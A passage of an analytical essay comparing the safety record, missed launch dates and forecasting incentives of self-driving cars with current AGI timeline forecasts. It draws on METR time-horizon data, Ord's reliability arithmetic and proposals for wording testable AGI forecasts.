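A study from outside Waymo reached similar results. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68% fewer than among human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small.

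The table converts the rates into average miles between events.

| Event | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote assistance | 206 | Not applicable |
| Any contact, however slight | 166,000 | Unknown |
| Crash a person would typically report to the police | 780,000 | 246,000 |
| Crash with any injury | 1.5 million | 265,000 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 90 million | 4.7 million |

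The rows cover different places and periods. The first two use Hubbard's California figures for the third quarter of 2026, the third uses Teoh and colleagues' four cities, and the last two use Waymo's five areas. The human figures for reportable crashes and injury crashes are close because Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. These choices affect the size of the reduction, but Teoh and colleagues found a large reduction with their own method.

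*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides another check, without needing mileage figures from the companies. It compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, as we would expect if a company had prevented them more successfully than other crashes. The method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

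Some of Waymo's safety advantage comes from being compared with the human average, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. To account for the age of cars, an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo also compared Waymo with recent cars driven by humans. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than the recent ones. In California, Waymo's cars also drive nearly half their miles with nobody aboard to be hurt, but Waymo had 82% fewer airbag deployments than human drivers, and those don't depend on passengers.

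The comparisons cover surface streets in mapped areas with hardly any snow. They leave out other companies' cars and freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Within those limits, Waymo's cars, with their remote assistants, are safer than the average human driver.

### When a whole fleet has the same problem

RAND's formula treats each mile as a separate trial. This works for events like a child running into the road, which usually affects one car, but not for an event that affects every car in a city. Waymo could drive hundreds of millions of miles and encounter only a few large power cuts.

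Remote assistance is especially vulnerable to such events. Waymo's California cars stopped for help about 73 times an hour on average in the third quarter of 2026. If they got stuck independently and at a steady rate, more than 105 stops in an hour would be very rare, so a small team could keep up. But the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a backlog because cars across the city sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights at the same time.

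According to a company statement quoted by Brooks, Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". That should prevent another backlog, but humans also check fewer of the cars' decisions as a result. Koopman wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before one happens.

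The 2026 freeway pause affected the whole fleet for much longer, more than two months. Waymo's California rides fell from 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, though weak summer demand may have contributed. A taxi company can take one bad driver off the road and keep the rest working. Waymo's cars all use the same driving software, so the company may have to withdraw all of them from a type of road when there is a fault, though it can also send a fix to every car at once.

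## Did money and hiring push the dates early?

When carmakers named 2021 as the year for self-driving cars, nobody could yet measure how close the cars were to being safe enough. But an early date clearly raised a company's value, because investors pay less for distant profits. If they want a return of 10% a year, a business that will be worth $10 billion in three years is worth $7.5 billion now, while one that will take ten years to get there is worth only $3.9 billion. A founder who convinces investors of the earlier date therefore nearly doubles the company's price.

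### Paying for engineers

General Motors agreed to buy Cruise in March 2016, after less than six weeks of talks. Investors had last valued Cruise at around $90 million, and Fortune (2016) reported a price of more than $1 billion. GM (2016) recorded only $581 million at closing, about half of it in shares. *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation* (Primack, 2016) attributes the gap to GM's narrow definition of the price. GM had also promised money to key people who stayed, and further awards if Cruise reached technical and commercial milestones. GM valued Cruise's intangible assets, mostly unfinished research, at $130 million, so most of the price was for what GM hoped to achieve with the company.

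Uber bought the truck developer Otto that August, when Otto was barely six months old and had a couple of prototypes. Press reports put the price at $680 million, but IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* describes a different deal, based on court documents. Uber paid $100,000 in cash, presumably to each of Otto's roughly 90 employees, and promised them a total of about 12 million shares if they met milestones. At Uber's 2016 valuation, the shares were worth about $566 million, or roughly $6 million per employee.

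Nearly 45% of those shares were for Anthony Levandowski, an Otto co-founder who had also helped found Google's self-driving project. Reuters (2017) reported that Waymo's lawyers valued his stock at more than $250 million and said it had begun to vest, or become his to keep, the day after he left Google. Uber later said none had vested before it fired him in May 2017. After a fall in Uber's share price, the remaining shares were worth at most about $220 million. Uber said it had "purchased talent, not technology", which was also its defence against Waymo's claim that it had bought stolen secrets.

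Ford announced in February 2017 that it would invest $1 billion in Argo AI over five years. Ford (2017) also repeated the 2021 date and promised Argo's employees a share of the company. "There's a war for talent these days," its chief executive, Mark Fields, told Fortune (2017). Argo wanted to hire 200 people, and shares in a start-up are more attractive to recruits when its product is expected in four years rather than fourteen.

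Google had created some of this competition. From 2010 it set aside bonuses and equity for some of its self-driving staff, and after several years it multiplied them by a number based on valuations of the project. One person's awards from four years of work grew sixteenfold, according to The Independent. Google made the largest payments in late 2015, almost five years before Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. The valuation method is not known, but any valuation depends partly on when income will start, so the staff stood to gain if Google believed in an early date. The payments also made it easier for staff to leave. Departures rose in 2016, and former members of the team later founded or ran Otto, Argo and Aurora.

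### Investors and analysts

In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund, a large technology investment fund, agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise for a 19.6% stake, which implies a value of about $11.5 billion. It would pay $900 million at closing and $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial deployment. GM expected the money to take Cruise to "commercialization at scale beginning in 2019". Later that year Honda invested at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Cruise's forecast therefore helped it to raise the first payment and Honda's money, but it could get SoftBank's second payment only when the cars were ready.

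GM said Cruise met the condition in late January 2022, when it began giving the public free rides without a safety monitor (Taipei Times, 2022). That was more than two years late. SoftBank never made the second payment of $1.35 billion. Instead, GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself (GM, 2022). SoftBank had invested about $1.2 billion by then, so it made roughly $900 million even though Cruise had missed its date.

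Analysts' valuations of Waymo changed with the date they expected driverless cars to arrive. In May 2017, the investment bank Morgan Stanley thought Waymo could be worth $70 billion, according to Shen (2017), in *Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival to Uber*. By 2018 its estimate was $175 billion, and in September 2019 it cut this to $105 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019) quotes the bank's admission that it had "underestimated how long safety drivers are likely to be present within cars". For an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a delay of just over five years would justify a 40% cut, although Morgan Stanley also expected lower profits. In 2026 investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, still less than the bank's 2018 estimate, which it made before Waymo had opened a public service.

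Tesla's share price is harder to connect with its self-driving dates. In 2015 another Morgan Stanley analyst, Adam Jonas, thought a Tesla robotaxi service could be worth as much as $244 a share, more than half of his $465 target for the whole company. By September 2018 he had cut that estimate to $95. But Bloomberg's *Tesla's RoboTaxi Worth a Fraction of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Says* (2018) also quotes him as writing that most investors he spoke to gave the service no explicit value. If so, Musk's dates raised the share price less at that time than his critics assumed.

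There is little evidence that early dates also discouraged rivals from competing. Within about a month in the summer of 2016, Ford and GM confirmed plans for self-driving taxis, and Uber announced tests in Pittsburgh and bought Otto, according to Fortune's *Uber's $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016). The announcements seem to have encouraged companies to compete. GM did cite competition when it gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, but by then Waymo had a working service.

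### Selling the software before it works

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving in October 2016, years before it could deliver it. Customers paid thousands of dollars for it, as Graf reported in *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024), and the American price reached $15,000 in 2022. The date matters a great deal to a customer paying in advance, because someone who expects to keep a car for six years has almost no reason to buy software that will be ready in ten.

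Musk's 2018 pay award had no robotaxi target. It paid out as Tesla's market value rose and the company met revenue or profit goals, so a forecast that raised the share price could help him. Shareholders approved a new award in November 2025, and its goals include one million robotaxis in commercial operation and ten million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions. Those goals reward delivery, even if it is late, but the award also depends on Tesla's market value, which optimistic forecasts can still support.

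### What the courts decided

Tesla investors sued the company and Musk over statements from 2019 to 2023, including several of his predicted dates for self-driving. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 30 September 2024. News coverage focused on *puffery*, the legal term for praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes the order, which applied the term to three statements about timing, including one that the technology would be available "aspirationally by the end of the year".

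The judge rejected the claims about dates mainly because American law protects forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot show that the speaker knew they were false. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm's newsletter that also covers the Tesla case, this protection applied to the forecasts of when the technology would be ready. The court therefore did not dismiss all of Musk's dates as puffery.

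The investors also argued that Musk had a motive to mislead them. He had sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares during the period, at a profit of nearly $34 billion (Insurance Journal, 2024). On appeal, they argued that he had needed a high share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*).

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025 in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), writing that a financial motive was not enough. The court said Musk had sold his shares after the bad news came out, and his need for cash to buy Twitter was an innocent explanation. It said at least four of the eight disputed statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not given adequate grounds for thinking Musk disbelieved them. It also noted that Tesla had told California's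 regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported in January that the Ninth Circuit had refused to rehear the case. Another investor had brought a similar case in Texas in August 2025. Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* records that in April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that the company had already defeated "nearly identical allegations". *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, reports that GM has also won the dismissal of investors' claims about Cruise's technology.

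Tesla's customers are suing separately over the company's claim that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 the appeals court ruled that thousands of Californian buyers could not sue as a group, because they could not show they had all seen the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

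None of these rulings establishes that Musk believed his dates. The investors lost before trial, and American law normally prevents investors from demanding a company's internal documents until their case survives a motion to dismiss. They therefore never got to compare Tesla's private schedules with Musk's public statements.

### Motive or honest error?

People also finish late when they have nothing to sell, so the missed dates are not evidence of dishonesty. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when similar projects have overrun. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, about 1.6 times as long. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only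 49. The typical self-driving forecast needed at least twice the time allowed, which is worse but not very different.

Private plans are better evidence than public forecasts, since a company has less reason to mislead itself. Uber's internal baseline of 13 cities by 2022 was as optimistic as most public forecasts of the time. Ford said in 2022 that when it invested in Argo it had expected to bring Level 4 "broadly to market by 2021", according to Just Auto. Ford gave that account later, but it did commit $1 billion to the plan. GM was still buying more of Cruise in 2022, six years after the first purchase, and it lost far more on the company than it could have gained from good publicity.

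Spending does not prove that a company believed its exact date. Ford could have thought 2025 more likely and still invested in 2017. Records also show companies being more cautious in private. Waymo's staff were listing obstacles to expansion a year before the company publicly raised the prospect of a million trips a day. In January 2021 Musk predicted that Tesla's software would be more reliable than a human driver within the year. Appeal judges described the company's letters to California regulators around that time as "equivocal" about full autonomy by year-end. The judges did not think this difference came close to proving fraud, but it suggests that the public date was at the optimistic end of what Tesla believed.

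Many people with no money at stake were optimistic too. Some members of the public expected most cars to drive themselves by 2020, which was bolder than anything Ford promised. But the most optimistic answers tended to come from people who had heard of the companies' cars, so their optimism may have come from the companies' publicity.

Companies also seem to have copied one another, partly for financial reasons. BMW, Volvo, Ford and Lyft all chose 2021 within about 12 weeks in 2016, although they had different technology and were promising different things. Four separate engineering estimates would be unlikely to agree so closely. Five years is a round number, and a company that named 2028 just after a rival named 2021 would have looked slow, which makes it harder to raise money and hire.

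Funding can make public forecasts earlier even if everybody is honest. Suppose ten founders sincerely estimate how long a driverless taxi will take, and their answers are spread evenly from 3 to 12 years, with an average of 7.5. If only the three with the earliest dates get funding and survive to make announcements, the public will hear an average forecast of 4 years, which is 3.5 years earlier than the average for all ten.

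Ford, GM and Uber probably made mostly honest mistakes, since they acted on their forecasts and lost billions. Their need for money and engineers probably led them to publicize those forecasts more and make them more precise. Tesla is harder to judge because it was selling the software throughout, so a missed date hurt it much less than it hurt Ford. The planning fallacy can explain why Musk kept repeating a failed forecast, since people who fall for it typically ignore their own record, but he also had less reason than most to correct the forecast.

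Sceptics have incentives too. In October 2022 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were "a long way off" (Fortune, 2022). He was closing Argo and had to justify the loss. Leaving a field where nobody can make a profit looks wiser to shareholders than falling behind Waymo. Uber also had a reason to cast doubt on its own projections after Waymo sued it.

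Independent critics risk little by giving a very late date, such as Steven Shladover's 2075 for cars that can drive themselves everywhere. Rodney Brooks risked more with his earlier dates, but he scores his own predictions. His reputation as a sceptic also gives him a reason to doubt that today's robotaxis are truly driverless.

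## What does this suggest about dates for the top levels of AGI scales?

AGI forecasters also have numbered levels to make predictions about, partly modelled on those for self-driving. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale. They hoped it would provide a common language for comparing systems and measuring progress, as the levels of autonomous driving do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed its staff a different five-level scale in July 2024, according to Bloomberg.

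| Level | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: at least as good as an unskilled person | Chatbots |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents, which act on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Innovators, which help to invent things |
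| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Organisations: AI that does the work of a whole organisation |

DeepMind's scale also separates narrow systems from general ones. The chess computer Deep Blue is at Level 4 in the narrow column because it played better than nearly all skilled players. To reach Level 4 in the general column, a system must perform that well at most kinds of mental work, including learning new skills. The difference is a little like that between a driverless airport shuttle and a driverless car that can go anywhere.

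Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance, so a Superhuman system could still have a person checking its work. OpenAI's top level seems less compatible with such checking. Neither scale came with an agreed test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind acknowledged that the field still lacked empirical grounding and proposed measuring systems against a list of human cognitive abilities.

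### The current dates

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, gives one of the earliest dates. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the kinds of mental task people can typically do. He already gave dates around 2028 on his blog in 2011, so his forecast has not kept moving as Musk's did.

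Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity.

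A panel polled in April and May 2026 gave much later dates for a harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. Both dates assume that AI reaches the milestone this century, and would be later without that assumption.

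These forecasts can all be right, because an agent could match a typical person at typical mental tasks in 2027 and still be worse than a good tax lawyer in 2045. "AGI by 2028" is therefore about as vague as "self-driving by 2020" was. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter did define AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to a comparison of definitions by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

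### What the two kinds of forecast share

The top levels of both scales require a system to work in most settings, with few exceptions. A developer can do well at Level 4 driving by choosing an easy city, but has no such choice at Level 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is similar because it covers "every" occupation. As an invented example, suppose AI passes the standard in 50 occupations at dates spread evenly over the next 20 years. It will have passed in half of them after ten years, but it will reach the milestone only when it passes in the last one, after 20 years.

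AI already does much better at some kinds of work than at others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's latest evaluation that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train AI on millions of coding or mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such way to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

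There is also a financial incentive to predict early dates for AI, as there was for self-driving. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said of the shortest AI timelines that "a lot of it is honestly just fundraising". He also made the best-known comparison between self-driving and AI in that interview.

### The march of nines

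In about 2014 a friend gave Karpathy a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars. He thought the technology was very close, but it took another decade. He explained the delay as a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as the one before.

If he is right, a product that needs five nines (99.999%) is only a fifth of the way there when it first works nine times in ten, which is enough for an impressive demonstration. Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

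He applied this only to work where failure has severe consequences. He included serious software, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but not the casual programs that people now write with AI for fun. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that one serious mistake every seven years might be too strict a standard for a coding agent. But Patel added that an agent that writes code constantly would get through seven years of human work much sooner.

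The march of nines is a rule of thumb from Karpathy's own experience as an engineer, and he gave no data to show that each nine takes the same amount of work. METR's measurements allow a rough calculation for AI.

### From 50% to 99%

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it, and finds the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It calls this the agent's 50% *time horizon*. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems now have a horizon of about a working week, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

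Few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of the week's tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out what an agent can do more reliably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's together. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *T*, the chance of success is

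*p = 2^(−t ÷ T)*

Solving for *t* gives the longest task the agent can do with a success rate of *p*:

*t = T × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)*

For 99% success, ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) is 0.0145, so the task has to be 69 times shorter than one the agent completes half the time. The agent's 50% horizon must double about six times before it can complete the original task 99% of the time. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

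| Success rate needed | Longest task | Doublings until it reaches 40 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 hours | 1.6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 |
| 99.99% | 21 seconds | 12.8 | 46 |

On this model, when agents can complete half of all week-long tasks, they are still almost two years away from taking over a week-long job that needs 99% success. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another year. Ord estimated about two years per nine because METR's doubling time was seven months in 2025.

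The wait depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Six doublings would take 39 months at the first rate and 18 at the second.

### Where the model fits poorly

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis in which agents fail more often early in a task than later. That analysis raises *t ÷ T* in the formula to the power of *k*, which is about 0.6 for most AI systems. The tasks an agent can do with 99% reliability are then about 1,160 times shorter than those it can do with 50% reliability, instead of 69 times. An agent with a 40-hour horizon could do only two-minute tasks with 99% reliability, and the wait would grow from 22 months to 37.

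METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring these would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

There is also a dispute about whether the failure rate falls at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve as a falling rate. Running each task several times can help distinguish these explanations. For five leading systems in METR's older data, the repeated runs were evidence against a falling rate, but only under assumptions that Zhao could not verify. The newer data gave no clear answer.

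In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate overall doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. A company that could identify the first group in advance could use the agent only for those tasks, much as Waymo chose streets its cars could handle. But METR runs each task only about six times, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of six successes in a row. GPT-5's true success rate on the first group may therefore be much lower than 99%.

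The formula also predicts near-perfect results on very short tasks, but METR (2026) found that AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. In one alternative calculation, METR assumed that they fail at least one task in 200, however short. They could then not reach 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks, and doubling the horizon would not change that. Developers would have to remove the occasional failures separately.

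The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This does not show that the trend will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several curves that give similar values for the past but very different forecasts.

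All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's but improves equally fast, the field is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the latest rate. If the work also requires 99% reliability, the two delays total almost four years on Ord's original model.

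### Retries

A car that hits a pedestrian cannot try again, but an AI system that writes a bad program often can. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and somebody can recognise a correct answer, seven attempts give

*1 − 0.5^7 = 99.2%*

This is a much easier way to reach 99% than doubling the horizon six times. It works less well if the agent always fails at some tasks. If tasks split into thirds as they did for GPT-5, and the agent has a 50% chance on each task in the mixed third, seven attempts would raise the overall success rate only from 50% to 66%.

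Mathematics suits retries almost perfectly, since one correct proof makes up for any number of failures. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. It reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Moving the forecast later because self-driving predictions had been too early would have made it even less accurate.

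Retrying doesn't help when the first mistake does the damage, as when an agent deletes a customer's records or sends money to the wrong account. Retrying also requires a reliable way to check the result, and checking a business strategy or a new line of research may take years.

### Software without cars or permits

Waymo has to buy, charge and clean each car it adds to its fleet. Patel argued that running another copy of an AI system costs far less than building another car, and that today's systems already have much of the perception and common sense that self-driving developers had to create. Karpathy doubted that all of this came without further work, but agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

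AI sales support Patel's view. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. But he has found no large effects on employment or economic output so far, which is what most forecasters had expected. Karpathy thinks AI will face its own versions of robotaxis' problems, such as insurance, public hostility and a reliance on remote staff who quietly help the machines.

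These obstacles affect the use of AI more than its level on DeepMind's scale. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" among the scale's principles. A system would reach Level 5 once it had the required ability, even if no regulator allowed its use. That removes one cause of delay, but makes the milestone closer to a demonstration than to a working service.

### AI that speeds up AI research

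Unlike self-driving cars, AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimate that Anthropic's systems were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and their tentative attribution of 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the horizon's doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the six doublings from 50% to 99% would take 11 months instead of 22.

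The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when other companies' systems are included. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster progress on checkable tasks may also not help much with the judgement tasks where AI is weakest. Still, the estimated speed-up is the best reason to expect predicted AGI dates to be more accurate than predicted self-driving dates, because nothing comparable happened in driving.

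### How recent AI forecasts have done

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, but AI experts did too. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April.

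The exception was company leaders, whom Todd found slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well by assuming six to 18 months for anything the leaders promised in six. That is one to three times as long as promised, which is close to the driving record, where the median was at least twice as long. The errors in AI look small mainly because the forecasts covered short periods.

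*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks especially loud predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had missed, including Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Hassabis is a company leader too. If AGI in his sense took twice as long as the two to three years he forecast, it would arrive between 2030 and 2032. Todd's rule gives 2028 to 2035. Neither range deserves much confidence, because the first uses a ratio from a different technology and the second applies a rule about months to a forecast in years.

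Todd's evidence also has limits. Many of his examples are benchmarks with checkable answers, where AI performs best, and a benchmark score is a kind of demonstration. But his revenue figures reflect more than demonstrations, because customers were paying for AI that was already useful to them.

Driving is also a single case, and people who cite it chose it after they knew it was late. Somebody who chose mathematics instead would conclude that experts are decades too pessimistic. A fair comparison would start with a list of technologies made before anyone knew the results. The driving record can show how a forecast goes wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI forecasts will go wrong.

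### Which claims the record bears on

The self-driving record is most relevant to claims that AI will work without a human check in nearly every setting, on tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. OpenAI's fifth level is the clearest example, because an organisation makes many kinds of decision over months or years, often with no quick way to tell whether they were right. Covering so many settings is also a problem for the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, but that milestone requires only that AI can outperform professionals, not that employers leave it unsupervised.

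The self-driving record is much less relevant to OpenAI's fourth level, because an AI system that helps to invent things can fail most of the time and still be valuable. Legg's Minimal AGI falls in between. A typical person makes plenty of mistakes, so it doesn't have to be very reliable, but "the kinds of things people can typically do" covers a wide range. Whether his forecast comes true may depend on how many gaps in that range a judge will overlook.

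For any of these claims, the date of the first impressive result is a poor guide to when people can stop checking the system's work. Even at AI's current rate of progress, the reliability arithmetic gives a gap of one to four years, and the gap is longer for work that can't be scored automatically.

### How to word a date

A forecast of AGI could avoid most of the disputes over the driving forecasts if it were worded like this:

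*By 31 December 2030, one AI system on public sale will complete at least 99% of 1,000 tasks from 50 desk occupations as well as a professional at the 90th percentile. An independent body will choose the tasks after the system's release and mark the results without knowing who did the work. Nobody will help the system or select its best attempts. Probability: 30%.*

The date and the probability are invented, but each of the other details settles an argument that came up over self-driving cars. "On public sale" rules out private demonstrations, the ban on help rules out remote assistance, and choosing the tasks after the release prevents the developer from picking an easy operating domain.

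The forecaster should also specify the software around the AI system. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to AGI Society. A forecast that it would reach 90% would have been right only with the second setup.

A test like this is practical, unlike a test of road deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for cars, about 300 tasks in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time. Showing the same for each of 50 occupations would take about 15,000 tasks, so a forecast that says "every occupation" would be much more expensive to test.

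The probability lets others score the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's 65% would score 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it is more useful to give probabilities for several years, such as 2028, 2030 and 2035, and to keep the old ones on record after revising them.
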